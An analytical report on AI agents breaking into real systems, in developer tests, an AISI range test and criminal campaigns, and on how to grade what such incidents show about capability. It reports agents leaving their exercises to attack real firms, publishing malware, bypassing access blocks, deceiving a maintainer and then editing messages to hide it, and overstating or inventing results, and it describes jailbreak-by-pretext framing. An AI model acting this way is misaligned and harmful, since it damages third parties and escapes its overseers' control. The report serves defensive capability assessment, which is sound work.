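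In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company on the internet and attacked it instead. This happened in four runs. Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, because a document in the exercise suggested that its target would install a package with that name. Fifteen real systems ran the code before PyPI's security systems removed the package about an hour later. One of the fifteen, a security company's malware scanner, exposed credentials that Claude then used to enter the company's database.

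That attack took a great deal of persistence. To publish the package, Claude needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It took hundreds of actions looking for a phone number to register one, and even tried to obtain money to pay for the number, before it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The final break-in is much weaker evidence of hacking skill. Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages to inspect them. Anthropic reports only one that leaked usable credentials, and Claude hadn't chosen that company or even known that it existed. Its package happened to run on a system with the relevant weakness.

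In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others. It got into one company's web application by reading credentials from an exposed debugging page and using SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a website's database runs an outsider's text as a command. The model stopped when it identified the system as real.

A search this wide will usually find a weak target, even if the chance of getting into any one system is tiny. The company that Claude entered was probably among the weakest of those it looked at, so the success is weak evidence of how Claude would do against an average one.

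Anthropic identified a fourth incident in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others and, based on a preliminary assessment, doesn't consider it more severe.

All seven runs were long, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each. Anthropic said that in the first three incidents Claude relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and used no complex vulnerabilities. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks, which is further evidence of weak defences. Willison (2026) called these incidents "less impressive" than OpenAI's, and that seems right. They show that Claude could work alone for many hours and break into poorly protected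 systems, but not that it could find new flaws in well-protected ones.

### What does the figure of 141,006 runs measure?

Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, produced the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed. The total counts the runs in which Claude could have had internet access, including many in which it presumably never tried to attack anything outside the exercise, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds when it tries to break into real systems.

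For a run to become an incident, Claude had to have a working connection, find a real system, decide to attack it and get in. Only the last of these directly tests hacking skill. Six incidents in 141,006 runs would mean a 50% success rate if Claude attacked real systems in 12 runs, but a 1% rate if it attacked them in 600.

The figure also omits some runs with internet access, because the first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first stage flagged and found no further cases as severe. That makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked a serious incident. But many of the 481 million transcripts come from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so their total is an even worse denominator for a success rate than the earlier figure.

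A change in a model's willingness to take harmful actions can also look like a change in its skill. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, an OpenAI agent doing health research got past access blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Unlike the agents in the other incidents, it hadn't been asked to hack anything. Information Age reported in November that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. It also reported that the prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

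How much capability the breach shows depends on the kind of block the agent got past. Some websites only turn away visitors that look automated, and an agent may get past such a filter by changing how it identifies itself. Getting past a properly enforced login without a password is usually much harder. Unless OpenAI or the portal's operators establish which kind of protection the agent overcame, the incident shows only that an agent with an ordinary research task can respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it. This is better evidence of the agent's willingness to ignore a barrier than of its ability to defeat a strong one.

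### The AI Security Institute's own incident

The British government's AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

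Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, so the large gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it looks. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Much of the activity came from a single agent's sustained effort.

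In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The maintainer's refusal is evidence about the target as well as the agent. The project had a working defence, since someone read proposed changes and was prepared to reject them. But one failed attempt is weak evidence of how hard the target was. The same result could have come from a maintainer who would catch the agent every time or from one who would catch it only one time in ten.

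Other projects may not be as safe. A busier or less suspicious maintainer might have accepted the same code, and an agent can approach many projects at once. The institute thought the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In another case, a member of the public who suspected the agent's code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

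The agents' motives are easier to explain than their lack of success. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go outside the exercise to solve the task. But agents also went outside it in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. At most, the incident shows that an agent can plan and sustain a campaign of deception against real people without being told to. It doesn't show that the agent is good at deception, since the most serious attempts failed.

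### Why were most of the methods basic?

Martin wrote in a September review of the summer's incidents for The Record that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests, and that in most cases they "got in through basic means", such as reusing exposed credentials. The Anthropic and Google break-ins fit that description closely, but the Hugging Face one fits only partly, because the agents there had to find new flaws before the harvested credentials became useful.

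These incidents also weren't a fair sample of what the models could do. An agent that reaches the open internet can choose from a huge number of systems, and it doesn't need to spend days on a difficult one when an easy one is available. Several of the incidents also had a common origin. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to its earlier reporting of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". That the agents mostly used basic methods is therefore good evidence that weak systems are easy to find, but it is poor evidence that the models couldn't have broken into stronger ones.

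## What do attacks by criminals and states using AI agents show?

OpenAI and Anthropic could read the commands their own agents had run, but investigators of a hostile attack usually see only one side of it. An AI developer can read what a customer asked its model to do but knows little about the victim's defences, so it has to infer how strong the target was. A security company watching the victim's network sees the commands but not who or what wrote them, and has to infer whether an AI agent took part.

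### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude for espionage. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

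The attackers built software that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, including mapping networks, finding flaws, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

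An AI agent's share of the work in an attack can differ from its share of the skill. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operator therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the working time. But the review may have been essential, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. An operator who could tell real findings from false ones supplied a skill that working time doesn't measure, so the campaign is a lower bound on what Claude and its operators could do together.

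If "a handful" of the 30 targets means five, the group got into about 17% of them, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Even at 35%, it would fail against most targets. The number of targets is more informative than the percentage, because reports of real attacks seldom include the failures. However, Anthropic didn't describe how well any of the 30 organisations were defended or how hard the group tried at each, so we can't tell how difficult the successful intrusions were.

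Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its account. The report names no victims and includes no attacker addresses, code samples or logs. Anthropic based the 80–90% estimate on the operation's pace, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it didn't publish the calculation. It may have had good reasons to protect the victims, and its claim that Claude took part is credible because it could see Claude's activity directly. The claim that the campaign was "highly sophisticated" is harder to accept on trust because, by Anthropic's own account, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and their custom software mostly connected those tools to Claude.

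Anthropic regarded the invented results as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person approving their steps.

### Two intrusions recorded by Sysdig

Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, has published much more detail about two attacks from 2026. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May that began at a programming notebook, a web application for running code. The victim had left the notebook open to the internet and hadn't installed the update that fixed a known flaw in it.

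Everything after that depended on credentials. The attacker found two cloud access keys on the first machine and used them to retrieve a login key for a second. A file there contained the password for an internal database, whose contents the attacker copied in under two minutes. None of these steps required a new flaw. The victim had left out several basic protections, so the target was weak, at least along this route.

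Sysdig's timestamps for the attack span about 69 minutes, although its headline finding is that the whole chain took less than an hour. Sysdig recorded no activity for 48 of the 69 minutes, between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud keys, so the active part of the attack took about 21 minutes. A person may have used the pause to move the keys from one tool to another, in which case the agent didn't run the whole attack alone.

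The second case was an extortion operation that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) presents it as the first documented ransomware attack that an AI model ran from start to finish. The agent got into an internet-facing server through a flaw that the software's maker had already fixed, then entered a storage service that still had its default password. Clark mentions text planted on that first server and files captured "inside the jail", which suggests that the server was a decoy, though Clark never calls it one. If it was, somebody had set it up to be attacked, so breaking into it is almost no evidence of skill.

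The real target was a separate production server with a database open to the internet. The agent logged in with the password for the database's most powerful account. Sysdig doesn't know where that password came from, which is the most important gap in the case. If the operator bought the password or stole it earlier, the hardest step was done before the agent started.

Once inside, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then deleted entire databases. The deletions took little skill, since an administrator can delete a database with a single command. The extortion was badly done. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note also appears as an example throughout Bitcoin documentation. It belongs to a working wallet, so the operator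 may have chosen it, but the model may also have reproduced it from its training data.

The best evidence of the agent's skill is how it handled errors. When an administrator account it had created didn't work, it found the cause and sent a correct 15-line fix 31 seconds after the failed login. The mistake was in the agent's own code, so the fix shows competent troubleshooting more than an ability to overcome defences. Clark concludes that none of the techniques were new or sophisticated.

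### How do investigators know that an AI was involved?

The evidence of AI use differs greatly between cases, and so does the main uncertainty.

| Case | Evidence of AI use | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Anthropic's view of Claude's activity | How much skill the operators supplied |
| May 2026 intrusion | The style, order and timing of the commands | Whether a person was relaying them |
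| JADEPUFFER | Explanatory comments, rapid corrections and a response to planted text | Where the database password came from |
| European Commission | An official's statement that investigators had identified an AI hacking tool | What the tool did |

For the May intrusion, Clark relies on four signs. The attacker seemed to guess which tables an unfamiliar database contained. The commands included a comment in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do". They also separated and shortened their output in ways that suit a program reading it. Later commands reused values that earlier ones had revealed.

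Some of these signs are weaker than they look. The attacker asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before opening the first table, so if that request worked, it didn't need to guess. Clark also argues that the commands came too fast for a person, but eight sessions in 113 seconds is an average of one every 14 seconds. Someone pasting commands from a chatbot could come close to that, although using six internet addresses at once would be awkward by hand. A language model very probably wrote the commands, but it is less certain that no person was choosing between its suggestions. Sysdig later acknowledged that it had observed the agent's actions in this attack but never its "brain".

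The evidence for JADEPUFFER is better. In sessions weeks apart, the agent acted on ordinary written text that the target presented to it, which a conventional scanner would have ignored. A person could also have read the text, but would have struggled to write more than 600 separate pieces of attack code as fast as the agent did. Defenders can set up this kind of test deliberately by planting such text.

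Proof that an AI took part in an attack doesn't establish how capable the AI is. The same commands could come from a leading model on its first attempt or from a weaker one after failing a hundred times against other targets, and the victim's logs would look much the same.

### Artex and the European Commission

Investigators have better evidence when they recover the attacker's software. Artex, an open-source penetration testing framework released in July 2026, directs several AI agents towards a goal written in plain language. It has no built-in model, so the operator connects it to one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and other attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organisations.

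The FBI lists familiar weaknesses, including leaked credentials, weak administrator passwords, missing login checks and common flaws in web applications. Artex did particularly well against systems that owners tend to neglect, such as supplier portals and old services. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, describes the attackers as logging in rather than breaking in, because they often used access the victim had already granted to somebody. Even so, some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

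On the Artex systems that attackers controlled, the most common models were from DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. Independent tests give some idea of what such a model can do. In the matched-pair experiment with 40 people, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got into the outer zone of the simulated network on its own but not into the internal one. When the attacker's skill is roughly known, a break-in is evidence about the target. Unless an expert operator supplied the difficult steps, many attackers could probably have broken into an organisation that Artex entered with a model like this.

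Reports of the damage need careful reading too. According to the FBI's alert, an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, "enabled access to" more than 2,250 of their clients' systems. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted a version that refers instead to "attempted sign-ins". The first wording means that one weak supplier gave the attackers access to thousands of organisations, while the second leaves open the possibility that every attempt failed.

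Less is known about the most prominent case, an attack on the European Commission. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and lost the use of payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed the use of AI but didn't name the tool. The link to Artex comes from an EU official, who told Politico that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool, according to *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

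The ten days of disruption are a poor measure of what the attackers achieved, because the Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly. Investigators didn't yet know whether the tool, Artex, had made the intrusion possible or had only helped to find flaws, according to Le Fil IA's *Son pedigree est déjà bien chargé* (2026). AI agents wrote that article, and no person checked it before publication.

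The Commission had already disclosed two other incidents in 2026, one involving flaws in Ivanti software and one in the Commission's cloud infrastructure. Officials haven't linked them to the October attack. They show that attackers had found ways into the Commission's systems before, but a break-in to one system is only weak evidence of how hard another is to breach. Until investigators publish how the October attackers got in, the case provides almost no evidence about AI capability.

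### What does a stalled attack reveal?

Dragos reported an attempted attack on a water utility in which the AI agent stalled before it reached the industrial control systems. Like the early failures on AISI's Cooling Tower range, the incident therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have operated the equipment.

A failure does provide evidence about the obstacle where the agent stopped. In the earlier example where nine targets in ten were weak, a failure raised the chance that the target was hard from 10% to 71% and lowered the chance that the agent was strong from 20% to about 9%. By the same reasoning, we should first conclude from the water utility case that a defense between the agent and the control systems may have worked.

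The agent's last actions would show how much can be concluded from its failure. If it tried a few obvious passwords and moved on, a decent password was enough to stop it, and a more persistent attacker might have got further. If it identified the barrier correctly and several sensible approaches all failed, the barrier was probably strong. If it never recognised the control systems as worth attacking, it lacked relevant knowledge. If the operator ended the attempt or ran out of money, the failure is little evidence about either the agent's capability or the target's defences. The best follow-up would be to have a human specialist continue from where the agent stalled.

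Failures inside successful attacks are useful for the same reason. The FBI reports that protective software on individual machines blocked Artex agents when they tried to spread to the servers that control a network's accounts. The agents also searched for Windows machines without that software, as a capable human intruder would. During the JADEPUFFER attack, the agent tried to forge a login using a signing key that many owners never change, but gave up when it found that this owner had set a custom key. (Clark's summary says an unchanged key was to blame, which is hard to reconcile with the log.) The custom key blocked that route completely, but the attack still succeeded because the database was exposed.

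### The National Cyber Security Centre's finding

The NCSC has seen more of these attacks than any single security company is likely to. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. Martin reports that they also said good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen.

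*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) makes clear that "tools" refers to the common security software that the agents run. The NCSC did credit the agent frameworks themselves, Artex and five similar ones, with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than a person, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. In its view, AI was using old methods on old weaknesses, but more thoroughly than people had.

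The FBI's statement that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks is compatible with the other agency's view, because the two agencies have different attackers in mind. A framework can make a beginner as capable as a typical criminal without giving the typical criminal a new method, which would still increase the number of competent attackers.

The NCSC's finding covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and the agency describes the current frameworks as noisy. A quieter attack using an unknown flaw would be less likely to appear in its evidence. As with the developers' own incidents, the finding shows what these attacks required, which may be less than the models could do.

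### Can modest skill cause wide harm?

If most organisations are weakly defended, an attacker doesn't need to be good at attacking well-defended ones. To show how much this matters, the table gives the expected number of successful break-ins per year if the modest and strong agents from the worked example attack its weak and hard targets at random.

| Attacker | Share of targets that are weak | 50 attacks a year | 5,000 attacks a year |
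|---|---|---|---|
| Modest agent | 90% | 43 | 4,310 |
| Strong agent | 90% | 47 | 4,740 |
| Modest agent | 10% | 7 | 690 |
| Strong agent | 10% | 27 | 2,750 |

When 90% of targets are weak, three extra units of skill increase break-ins by only about 10%, while a hundredfold increase in attacks multiplies them by 100. The NCSC's finding is therefore consistent with its warnings. The finding concerns the skill of the attackers the NCSC observed, who were exploiting weaknesses that others could have exploited. Risk, the subject of the warnings, also depends on how many attacks take place, how many organisations are open to them and how much harm each break-in does to the victim.

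In its annual review, the agency judged it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028. Martin reports that it also expected China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. Both forecasts could come true without AI inventing a new kind of attack. According to the review, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists.

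It is harder to establish how many organisations are weak, because a list of victims doesn't show how many others resisted. Tests of systems that weren't chosen because they had been breached are better evidence. When the British government used AI to examine its own live systems, it found hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities. A well-defended organisation can also depend on a poorly defended supplier, and the FBI warns that agents can map such relationships.

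Price also matters. Clark describes the change behind the May intrusion as "one of cost, not capability", because an agent can adapt to a new target without anyone writing new attack software. Some criminals are also avoiding the cost of the model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups using Artex to steal access keys for AI models, then using those keys to run the search for more.

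Cost and skill aren't completely separate, though. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can now find in minutes. Finding it takes long searching more than expertise, and an agent can keep searching for as long as its operator can pay. A weakness that was hard for people to find may therefore become easy to find without any improvement in the model, just as a larger compute budget raised success rates in AISI's tests.

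The argument that modest skill is enough treats every break-in as equally harmful, but some of the worst outcomes, such as a long power cut, would probably require an attack on well-protected systems. The argument also depends on many targets being weak. In the lower half of the table, where only 10% of targets are weak, the modest agent's break-ins fall by about 84%, and a strong agent achieves four times as many as a modest one. Better basic security would stop much of what the NCSC saw in 2026, but the capability of the best models would then account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

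## Which features of an incident support a conclusion about capability?

Only some of the facts in an account of a break-in help to show what the agent can do. The grading method below combines evidence from tests, experiments and real attacks. It is not an established standard, and nobody has checked it against incidents for which the right answer is known.

The grades are rough judgements. A strong grade means the observation might be at least ten times as probable under one explanation as under another. A moderate grade means about three times as probable, and a weak grade means less than twice.

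| Feature | Direction of the evidence | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the flaw | Towards capability if the agent discovered it, towards weakness if a working exploit was public | Strong in well-studied software, moderate elsewhere | Discovery is often the hardest step, but neglected software may have obvious flaws |
| Patch status | Towards weakness if the owner had missed an old fix, towards capability if everything was up to date | Strong for weakness, weak for capability | Old flaws often have ready-made exploits, while an updated system may still have a guessable password |
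| Length of the attack chain | Towards persistence and planning if it was long | Moderate for persistence, weak for hacking skill | Most agents can pass an easy step, but fewer can keep going through thirty |
| Recovery from failed steps | Towards capability if the agent found the cause and changed its approach | Moderate | Repeating a command with small changes takes only patience |
| Tools built during the attack | Towards capability if a tool did something that existing ones couldn't | Moderate, or weak if it repackaged public techniques | Models write routine code quickly, so the amount of code means little |
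| Active defenders | Towards capability if the agent continued after they responded | Strong | Defenders make the target harder during the attack |
| Starting access | Towards capability if the agent began outside without credentials | Moderate | A position inside can remove the hardest step |
| Human help | Away from the model if a person chose the route or corrected mistakes | Moderate to strong | The success then measures the person and the model together |
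| Compute spent | Towards capability if the budget was small | Moderate | In AISI's example, 25 times as many tokens added about two Rasch units |
| Targets attempted | Away from capability if there were hundreds | Strong | Even a modest agent will probably get into one of them |
| Repeatability | Towards capability if most fresh attempts succeed | Strong on a hard target, negligible on a weak one | Repetition rules out luck, but any agent can repeatedly enter an open system |

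An analyst shouldn't multiply these grades together, because the features overlap. If an agent discovered a flaw, no patch existed, and the agent probably had to write its own tool to exploit it. Three moderate grades would multiply to a ratio of 27, although all three came from the same discovery. It is safer to start with the hardest step and then adjust:

1. List the steps that the attack needed and find the hardest one that the agent completed itself.
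2. Estimate how difficult that step was, from expert scoring or other attackers' results.
3. Take away credit for anything the agent received from elsewhere, such as a stolen password, an operator's correction or another agent's discovery.
4. Adjust for the compute budget and the number of targets attempted.
5. Check whether the agent can do it again.

### Why the hardest step matters more than the number of steps

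An agent can't complete an attack chain without completing its hardest step, so:

P(whole chain) ≤ P(hardest step)

A single success therefore sets a lower bound of b − 2.9 on skill, where b is the difficulty of the hardest step. The bound holds even if the steps depend on one another, and adding easy steps doesn't change it.

Suppose a chain has 30 independent steps, each with a difficulty of −3, and an agent gets one try at each. The modest agent from the earlier example (θ = 0) would complete the chain 23% of the time and the strong one (θ = 3) 93% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 4, compared with 10.5 for a single step with a difficulty of 3. If the agents may retry each failed step once, the modest agent's success rate rises to 93%, and the ratio falls to 1.07.

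A long chain of easy steps is still worth recording because it is moderate evidence of persistence and planning, which an attacker also needs. In this example, an agent of modest skill that notices each failure and tries again completes the chain four times as often as an equally skilled agent that doesn't.

A step was necessary if the attack would have failed without it on the route the agent took. A successful attack proves that the attacker completed every necessary step, but any other step needs its own evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI confirmed that one agent developed an additional way to read data from a worker, which the main attack doesn't appear to have needed. This is further evidence of skill because investigators confirmed that the method worked. An agent's unconfirmed claim to have found a flaw would be much weaker evidence.

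Elapsed time is a poor guide to which step was hardest. In OpenAI's chronology, the agents first read a worker's files at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran a command on a worker at 16:07, about eleven and a half hours later. Spreading to several clusters took up to another 13 hours, although it relied mostly on harvested credentials.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. In a separate test on 19 July, OpenAI's agents took a published exploit for a recent flaw and adapted it to the machine they were on. That takes more skill than running a ready-made exploit but less than discovering the flaw.

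Starting access can include things that earlier attackers left behind. Also on 19 July, agents running another OpenAI model regained administrator access to an internal service with keys and code from the earlier activity. A report covering only that day would credit them with a break-in that was largely the result of that earlier activity.

### Grading three incidents

The next table applies the method to the Hugging Face intrusion, the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal and the attempted attack on a water utility. "Unknown" means the published accounts aren't enough to answer the question.

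| Feature | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the flaw | At least two new flaws, of unmeasured difficulty | Unknown | No new techniques observed |
| Patch status | No fix existed for the new flaws | Unknown | Unknown |
| Length of the attack chain | Long | Unknown | Long in the office network, but stopped at the industrial one |
| Recovery from failed steps | Extensive | Went around a block, by an unknown method | The AI repaired its tools after failures |
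| Tools built | Remote-control software for compromised workers | Unknown | A 17,000-line toolkit based on public techniques |
| Active defenders | Cut the agents off after two days | No known response at the time | Unknown |
| Starting access | 14 exposed user credentials | A public portal open to anonymous users | The office network was already compromised |
| Human help | None known during the attack | A research task, with no known instruction to attack | A person directed the operation |
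| Compute spent | Total unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Targets attempted | Several services, total unknown | Unknown | Several Mexican government organisations, total unknown |
| Repeatability | Other agents reproduced the techniques after the first ones shared them | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence of capability is strongest for Hugging Face, where it is at least moderate for the group of agents. That evidence would be strong if specialists found that either flaw was hard to discover. The evidence about a single agent is weaker because the agents pooled their work. For example, one agent confirmed that a technique for running commands would work but didn't run any, and the first command came soon afterwards. Other agents' later use of the technique shows that it was reliable, but not that each could have discovered it.

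The Medicare incident can't be usefully graded yet. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its model accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed non-public files. The prime minister also said that the agent wrote files to an internal server, a claim that investigators were still examining in September.

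Settling that dispute would clarify the harm more than the agent's capability. An agent that writes to a server has done more than one that only sees file names, but a badly configured server may let anyone write to it. The kind of barrier the agent got past, which is still unknown, would be better evidence of its capability.

The water utility incident provides moderate evidence of capability for some skills and weak evidence for others. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude identified one server as a gateway to industrial equipment, although the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of such equipment. That is reasonable evidence that the model supplied expertise the attacker lacked.

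Claude's toolkit had 49 modules, and Claude turned a basic remote-control program into a much more capable one within two days. This shows fast, persistent programming, but the underlying techniques were public, so it is weaker evidence that Claude could break into a hardened network. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a large list of default and company-specific passwords on the industrial gateway, but none worked. This shows that the password wasn't on the list, but not how well the gateway would have resisted a search for software flaws.

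### How a replay would separate skill from weakness

The best follow-up to an incident is a replay, in which investigators rebuild the target and repeat the attack under controlled conditions:

1. They restore the target from copies made before its owner repaired it, on an isolated network with invented data.
2. They give the same agent the same software, starting access and compute budget, and run it many times, each time on a fresh copy.
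3. They repair one weakness, repeat the runs, then restore it and repair another. They also test combinations of repairs.
4. They replace the agent with older models, professional testers and novices.

The second step matters because small changes in the set-up can alter the result. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, says an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change.

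Suppose an agent entered a company's network with a password that somebody had published. The company also had an old server without the latest security updates. The table gives invented success rates from a replay.

| Version of the network | The agent | Older model | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was on the day | 99% | 90% | 96% | 75% |
| Only the server updated | 99% | 90% | 96% | 75% |
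| Only the password revoked | 75% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Both repaired | 50% | 10% | 25% | 4% |

Even novices break into the original network three times out of four, so the incident is almost no evidence of the agent's skill. Revoking the password makes the network about 3.3 Rasch units harder to break into, which lowers every attacker's success rate.

Updating the server makes no difference while the password still works, because attackers don't need the server. Once the password stops working, the update adds another 1.1 units. Investigators who tested each repair only on its own would wrongly conclude that the old server was harmless.

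Comparing the attackers shows how skilled the agent is. In every version, its odds of success are about nine times the older model's and three times the professionals', which puts it 2.2 Rasch units above the older model and 1.1 above the professionals. The company was weakly defended and the agent was highly skilled, but the incident alone could have established only that the defenses were weak.

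If the agent's success rate in the replay had fallen like the older model's, to 25% and then 10% as the investigators made repairs, the break-in would have shown a weak target and no new capability.

Real results would be noisier. With 20 attempts by each attacker, investigators could easily tell success rates of 75% and 25% apart, but not 99% and 90%. Distinguishing the agent's 50% from the professionals' 25% would take nearly 60 attempts by each, and few investigators could hire that many professionals. Investigators should therefore put most of their effort into the repaired versions, where the attackers differ most.

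The agent's runs are much cheaper. Constantin reports a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, so 20 runs on each of the four versions would cost about $13,400. Rebuilding the network would probably cost more than the runs.

Irregular's tests show how informative a change of model can be. On CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, a gain of about 1.4 Rasch units.

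A replay of the Hugging Face attack would face two additional problems. First, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main attacker, a research model, after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026), so outsiders can't repeat the attack without the company's help. Second, investigators would need to run the attack with one agent, then ten, then several hundred, to find out how much the number of agents contributed.

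For the Medicare breach, it might be enough to have a tester with no special tools try to reach the same files on a copy of the portal as it was in June. If the tester reached them in a few minutes, the breach would be almost no evidence of the model's hacking skill.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's record in the incident and in tests

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack and later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Hugging Face may have been the easier target, but Sol's record doesn't establish that.

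Sol's agents achieved most of what they did at Hugging Face with help from other agents. One agent reproduced an existing exploit, and another used a credential from the agents' shared messages to read ten rows of protected data. Sol had no such help on Zero Energy. A fairer comparison would give Sol a working technique for entering the first machine and measure how far it got from there.

Sol's failures on Zero Energy don't show that it can't find new flaws either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges on real software and devices, and found and exploited serious zero-days. It also solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, though unreliably, with an average success rate of 27%.

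Irregular found that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets and in orchestrating attacks. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI likewise concluded that Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. On this evidence, Sol's main difficulty on Zero Energy may have been combining discoveries into a full attack. AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded under other conditions still applies.

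The failures are also weak evidence about the research model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. Its training in persistence and teamwork is useful in a long attack, so it might have done much better on Zero Energy.

To compare the two targets properly, evaluators need scored attempts on both by the same attackers. The research model has no public results on Zero Energy, and OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face attack. Sol is the only model linked to both targets, but its part in the attack wasn't a complete attempt that anyone could score.

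Taking part in an incident can be a sign that a model was failing at its assigned task. According to OpenAI, Sol's two unsanctioned actions in AISI's July range test were attempts to find a way into the simulated network. OpenAI also found that agents in the Hugging Face attack could become more likely to join in as their tasks got harder and as they used more reasoning tokens. A more skilled model might have finished the task and had no reason to go outside it.

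Sol's incident record is therefore consistent with its test record. Sol could use another agent's discovery against a live service and could find some new flaws itself, but it could not reliably carry out a whole attack.

### What incident reports leave out

Published accounts have different purposes, and few contain everything this method requires. The table compares OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, Dragos' article on the water utility, and a summary of the same water utility case in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

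| Information needed | OpenAI | Dragos | OECD summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, software and safeguards | Mostly, though the main model is unnamed | Model families, without versions | Model families |
| Starting access | Yes | Partly | No |
| Flaws and credentials used at each step | Yes | By type | Types of activity only |
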